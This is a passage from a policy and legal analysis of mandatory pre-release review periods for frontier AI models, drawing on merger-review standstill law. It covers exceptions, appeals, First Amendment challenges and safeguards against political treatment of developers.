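Excluding one country from a model release would be even harder. If Marlow launched Tern 1.5 in Canada during an American review, people in the United States could reach it through a Canadian account or a service that disguises their location. If it published the weights in Canada, people anywhere could download them. The duty should therefore cover releases anywhere in the world by a developer based in the United States or by its foreign subsidiaries. For a foreign developer, the most Congress could realistically do is forbid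 offering the model to American customers and hosting it on American cloud services.

If several countries adopted waiting periods, the delays could add up. Five 30-day reviews take 30 days if they all start together and 150 if they run one after another. Even when they start together, one late review delays the launch. If each review independently has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 59%. Governments could reduce this risk by accepting a common filing and sharing test results, while still making their own decisions.

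Foreign competitors are a more serious problem because they may publish an equivalent model without any review. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as in the British tests that Commey cites, a 30-day wait would use up 14% to 25% of the leading developer's head start in the market, and a 90-day wait would use up 43% to 75%. Either wait would not slow the developer's research by the same amount unless the law also restricted internal use.

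The lag also limits what a review can prevent. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait broke even at a harm of $600 billion. Suppose that harm would be spread evenly over two years, and that criminals could switch to an equally good foreign open-weight model after five and a half months. The review could then prevent only about 23% of the harm, and the break-even figure would rise to about $2.6 trillion.

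This calculation probably understates the benefit of waiting. Software companies can use five months to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, so a foreign model that arrives later may do less damage. Delaying the American release may also delay the foreign model, because foreign developers can train on a released model's answers. And a foreign copy doesn't affect the risk of an accident inside Marlow's own systems. But the argument is strong against holding back a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. The authority should test the best open-weight models from any country as they appear, and immediately clear any new model that is no more dangerous than those. If Marlow plans to publish the new model's weights, the authority should make this comparison with that model's safeguards removed.

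### Why most companies file and wait

These cases are few compared with the number of deals reported. Companies reported 22,235 deals to the American agencies in the ten years to September 2025, while Cooley's two avoidance cases cover more than twenty years. The OECD found 116 gun-jumping cases since 1991 across its members and associated countries. In roughly the same time, the European Commission alone received more than 7,000 notifications. The OECD's search missed some older cases and any breach that no authority found.

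Companies report their deals even when the review might go against them. In the year to September 2025, the American agencies took action against 18 deals on competition grounds, and the companies had reported 16 of them.

Merging companies have good reasons to wait. Nearly all notified mergers get through the first phase, so a typical company waits about a month and can then close. A company that closes early risks a fine and, in the EU, a deal that may be void. It will also probably have to deal with the same authority again. The OECD notes that new filings often reveal older deals that a company never reported, and that companies sometimes report such deals themselves after finding them in their records.

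The time limit for bringing a case affects this last decision. The OECD explains that the French authority has five years from the date the company should have filed, so a company that discovers an old breach may do best to keep quiet. Under EU law the breach continues until clearance, so the company gains nothing by keeping quiet. An AI law should follow the EU rule, at least for a model that the developer still offers or uses.

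Frontier developers release new models every few months, so they would deal with their regulator even more often than most merging companies do. That should make most of them reluctant to cheat. But a developer that expects a 90-day review every time has more reason to look for a way around it than a company that expects to wait 30 days once. Clearing harmless models quickly would therefore reduce avoidance as well as delay.

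Some developers will be unsure whether they have to file. FTC staff answer many questions from lawyers about the merger filing rules, and an AI authority could do the same for developers, perhaps within three working days. The authority could not fine a developer that described its update honestly and followed the answer. Developers would also find it harder to claim they were confused if they had never asked.

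## Providing exceptions, appeals and limits on the regulator

Even a company willing to wait for review may have a good reason not to. If Corvo were running out of cash, it might go bankrupt before Halden could complete the purchase. EU merger law lets companies ask for an exception in such a case. An AI law would also need exceptions, and a way for developers to challenge a wrong refusal.

### How merger law softens the wait

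Under Article 7(3) of the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission can grant a deal an exemption from the standstill, called a derogation, if the companies ask for one. It weighs the harm that waiting would do to the companies or others against the threat to competition, and it can attach conditions. Chambers reports that the Commission agrees only exceptionally, when the deal clearly does not threaten competition and one of the companies would otherwise suffer serious harm, such as bankruptcy. The Commission's merger statistics show that it granted 140 derogations between 1990 and May 2025, while deciding nearly 10,000 cases. It granted 14 in 2002, the most in any year, but only one in 2024.

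Article 7(2) has a separate rule for public bids, in which a buyer acquires a listed company's shares from many sellers. The buyer may take the shares before clearance if it notifies the Commission without delay and does not vote them, unless the Commission permits it to vote to protect the value of its investment. Marine Harvest argued that this rule covered its purchase of Morpol, a case reviewed in *Scope and implications of the standstill obligation* (Tayar and Lejeune, 2021). The EU courts disagreed because the company had bought its 48.5% stake from a single seller before making any public bid.

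The nearest AI equivalent is to let Marlow place encrypted weights with cloud companies while it keeps the keys. Marlow could then launch quickly after clearance, and a refusal would leave the cloud companies with files they can't use.

The Commission can also clear a merger on conditions, such as the sale of a plant. It has prohibited only 33 mergers since 1990, and companies usually resolve its objections by offering such remedies. Authorities generally prefer a sale to a promise about future prices, because a completed sale needs no further monitoring.

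### Exceptions for AI releases

The Article 7(3) test would not transfer easily to AI. A merger can be both urgent and harmless, as when Halden rescues a failing biscuit maker. With AI models, urgency and danger often go together. The better Tern 1.5 is at finding software flaws, the more a hospital's security staff need it and the more attackers want it. If the law required the model to be plainly harmless, the regulator would have to refuse the most important requests. It should instead assess the danger of the specific access requested, given who would get it and for how long.

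Urgent security fixes need the simplest exception. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak a week after Marlow launches Tern 1.5. If the fix had to wait for review, the faulty version might stay in use for another 30 days. This would happen often, since R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching. The law could let Marlow release a fix immediately if it only strengthens safeguards or restricts what the model does, and require a notice with test results within a day. Marlow might hide an upgrade in the fix, but the regulator could run its private test problems on the new version and treat any rise in dangerous abilities as an unreviewed release.

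Giving defenders early access to a model creates a risk that attackers will get in too, and the risk grows with the number of accounts. Suppose 50 organisations each give 200 employees access to Tern 1.5, and each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being taken over by an attacker. Over a 30-day wait, the chance that an attacker gets at least one account is about 56%. With five employees per organisation, it is about 2%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the regulator should limit the number of accounts per partner as well as the number of partners.

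Independent safety researchers need an exception too, because they may look for problems that the official tests leave out. Anthropic proposes that anyone whose early access could be misused, such as those given a version with reduced safeguards, should have security that matches the risk. It would generally leave evaluators free to publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information. A university laboratory may be unable to afford that security. Its researchers could work on the developer's computers instead, but the developer could then watch what they try. Marlow would also have a reason to invite friendly researchers, so the regulator should choose some of the researchers.

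A restriction on a model should also not prevent the people who could repair it from working on it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that export controls on Fable 5's weights might bar some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the problem that worried the government.

### Releasing a model on conditions

If tests find a danger in Tern 1.5, the regulator could still clear the model on condition that Marlow offers it only as a hosted service, or that only customers whose identity Marlow has checked can use its hacking capabilities. Anthropic already does something similar with Fable and Mythos.

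Some conditions are much easier to enforce than others. The regulator can see whether Marlow has published the weights, just as a merger authority can see whether Halden has sold a plant. A condition that Tern 1.5 must refuse to write attack code is more like a promise about prices, because somebody has to keep testing it. A new jailbreak could also defeat it even if Marlow did everything the regulator asked. Broken conditions accounted for most merger-procedure fines by value in 2025, so an AI regulator should budget for testing compliance.

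Conditions on use achieve little once the weights are public. A licence that forbids hacking won't stop a criminal, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Marlow would have to remove the dangerous ability before publication, perhaps by retraining it without certain data, and the regulator would have to test the result.

A condition can also outlast its purpose. If a freely available model is equally capable of hacking six months later, checking customers' identities may burden Marlow without protecting anyone. Each condition could expire after six months unless the regulator renewed it based on new evidence.

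### Appeals while the model is still current

Under S. 5616, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, the review office would have to explain any prohibition to the developer. The developer could request the 90-day re-review, which the office would have to prioritise, and could also ask the Secretary of Commerce to reconsider within 90 days.

In the earlier example, the office could have refused Fable 5 on 12 September 2026. If Anthropic had used the two remedies one after the other, the final answer might have come on 16 March 2027, 280 days after filing. The company actually replaced the model after 153 days. It could have saved time by starting both remedies at once, but a new review makes most sense after the developer has changed the model.

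The Secretary would also be reviewing a decision made by their own department. The bill mentions no appeal to a court. A developer could probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, but judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions.

The original FRONTIER Act gives developers stronger protection against its emergency orders. According to the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing. This matters a lot because no developer can prove that a model is safe. Each order must also state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. After the hearing, the developer can go to the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then to the appeals court there.

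A dispute earlier in 2026 gives some idea of how fast American courts can act. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, moved to bar defence contractors from doing business with it. The first ruling against these measures came about a month later (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 27 August, six months after the ban. For a model that lasts 153 days, only the first ruling would have come in time.

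A developer probably couldn't count on an early ruling in a safety case. A judge who had seen test results on a model's biological weapons risk would hesitate to allow its release before trial, especially if the developer planned to release the weights. The law could require a decision within, say, 21 days and let the judge appoint a technical expert. A later ruling might still help the developer with its next model by settling what evidence the regulator needs.

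### What merging companies recovered

Companies have recovered very little after European courts annulled merger prohibitions. Schneider, a French electrical equipment maker, bought nearly all of its competitor Legrand through a public bid before the Commission prohibited the merger in October 2001. A court annulled the prohibition a year later under a fast-track procedure. By then Schneider had agreed to sell Legrand, and it completed the sale in December 2002. It claimed about €1.7 billion in damages. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that Schneider had chosen to go through with the sale, and let it recover only the costs of taking part in the reopened review.

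UPS did worse. The Commission prohibited it from buying the delivery company TNT Express in January 2013, relying on an economic model whose final version UPS had never seen. The General Court annulled the decision for that reason in March 2017, but FedEx had bought TNT the year before. UPS also claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, but the General Court awarded it nothing in 2022 because it had not shown that the Commission's procedural error caused its loss.

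An AI developer seeking damages would face a similar problem of proof, because it would have to show that a lawful review would have cleared the model. In the United States, the federal government is also generally immune from damages claims over discretionary decisions unless Congress provides otherwise.

Full compensation could make a regulator too reluctant to refuse anything. At the $10 million a day assumed earlier, a wrongful 30-day delay would cost $300 million, three times the annual budget that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. A refund of the filing fee and priority for the developer's next model would be more practical, though neither would come close to covering a large loss.

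### Whether a duty to wait restrains speech

In American law, a prior restraint is an order or rule that stops people from speaking or publishing until officials or a court allow it. Courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If a model is speech, a duty to wait before publishing it can be challenged as a prior restraint. The challenge is strongest for open weights, because the developer wants to publish the model itself.

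The main precedents concern encryption. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, traces them to the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because programmers use source code, the version people write and read, to express ideas to each other. The court expressly did not rule on object code, the version a computer runs. It later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, but the case settled before the rehearing took place, so the ruling is not binding.

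Other appeals courts followed the same reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another agreed but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

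Rozenshtein thinks weights fall outside these cases because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read and serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's comparison to a padlock, which is not speech even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against protecting weights as speech.

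Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view, arguing that the law protects the music on a CD even though a CD is unreadable without a machine too. People also choose what goes into a language model, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis compares these choices to an editor's, which the Supreme Court protected in a 2024 case about social media. He concludes that a restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, but accepts that some national security laws pass that test.

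Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about the numbers themselves, but a court could avoid that question by considering the model's outputs instead. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI outputs are plainly expressive. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, disagrees and warns that protecting them would threaten safety laws. If outputs are protected, even requiring developers to wait before releasing hosted models could restrict speech.

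Even then, a duty to wait could be lawful. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an earlier version of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, distinguishes an outright ban on publication from a licensing procedure, which courts may accept if it has proper safeguards. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state censors, who, the state conceded, would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and must either approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and that a judge must then make a prompt final ruling.

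The table compares the first two requirements with the two bills and American merger review.

| Safeguard | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act orders | American merger review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed period | 90 days, with no lapse rule | 45 days, then 90, renewable | 30 days, longer after a second request |
| Authority bears the burden | Not stated | Yes | Yes, in court |
| Authority must go to court to keep blocking | No | No, the developer must | Yes |

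Merger review comes closest to meeting the *Freedman* requirements, although Congress designed it for company purchases, not speech. The Supreme Court has never fixed a general time limit for *Freedman* cases. In a 1971 case about obscene imports, it allowed customs officials 14 days to go to court and the court 60 more to decide. Giving an AI regulator 30 days to sue would exceed the 14 days customs officials had, but testing a model also takes longer than examining a photograph.

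These requirements are hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that open-weight releases should not go ahead automatically when the regulator misses a deadline. That rule would allow the longest restraint on the releases with the strongest claim to be speech. Instead, the regulator should have to go to a judge before the deadline to ask for more time, and explain what testing remains and what danger it suspects.

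Courts don't require all these safeguards if a rule doesn't depend on the content of speech. A duty to wait that depended only on computing power might be such a rule. But Mark and Scher think a court could treat tests for bioweapon instructions as regulating content, and the government would then need a compelling reason for them. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof of an imminent attack. A documented biological danger would probably satisfy a court more easily than a prediction that a model might escape control.

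Developers could also challenge the duty to notify as compelled speech. xAI is contesting a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to Lawfare, a judge refused in March to suspend the law but thought the company might still win. A confidential filing to a regulator is probably easier to defend than a forced public statement.

### Protecting developers from political treatment

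The dispute over military use of Anthropic's technology shows why developers might fear a regulator with power over their releases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper hearing beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three measures it took against the company. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI models. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a narrower case, over a different Pentagon rule, was still pending in August.

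The June order against Fable 5 revived the suspicion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and suggested public guidance on the threat and how to fix it. The government may have had a sound security reason for the order, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

Anthropic has proposed several limits on an AI regulator, and has an obvious interest in them. Under one, the regulator could act only if reports were missing, the evaluator was unsuitable, the evaluation had too little time or access, or the developer or its evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk. It could not act on its own view of the risk. That would restrain a hostile official, but it would give a great deal of power to evaluators whom the developers may have hired. A better rule would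 let the regulator use its own tests, but only against danger levels it had published before the developer filed.

Anthropic would also require equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. To make this enforceable, the regulator could publish each model's scores on the common tests, the length of its review and any conditions. If Tern 1.5 and a competitor's model had similar scores but only Tern waited 90 days, Marlow could use the figures as evidence in court.

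The regulator should also publish its reasons, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A judge could see the full version. S. 5616 would give the reasons only to the developer, while Congress would get yearly statistics. Published rules matter too, because a developer can't show that officials broke rules it has never seen.

Another of Anthropic's options would require the regulator to sue before imposing any remedy. In an emergency, the regulator could act first, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This resembles American merger enforcement and would also help meet the *Freedman* requirements. Court action would need time and lawyers from the regulator, so the law should require it only for refusals and long extensions.

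Favouritism by the regulator is harder to challenge than punishment, because a developer that gets an easy clearance won't complain. EU merger law lets competitors challenge a clearance. In 2006 an association of independent record labels persuaded the General Court to annul the Commission's approval of a merger between Sony's and Bertelsmann's music businesses, though the Court of Justice later set the judgment aside. Competitors of an AI developer could use the same right to obstruct a launch, so their lawsuits should not automatically suspend the launch.

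Deliberate delay might be the hardest abuse to prove. In the Anthropic case, the President announced the ban on social media and called the company "woke", but a more careful official could use every day the law allowed and then ask for the extension. To make this harder, the regulator could assign models to its testing teams in order of filing, unless early results showed that one was more dangerous. It could also keep political appointees out of the case until the team had written its findings.
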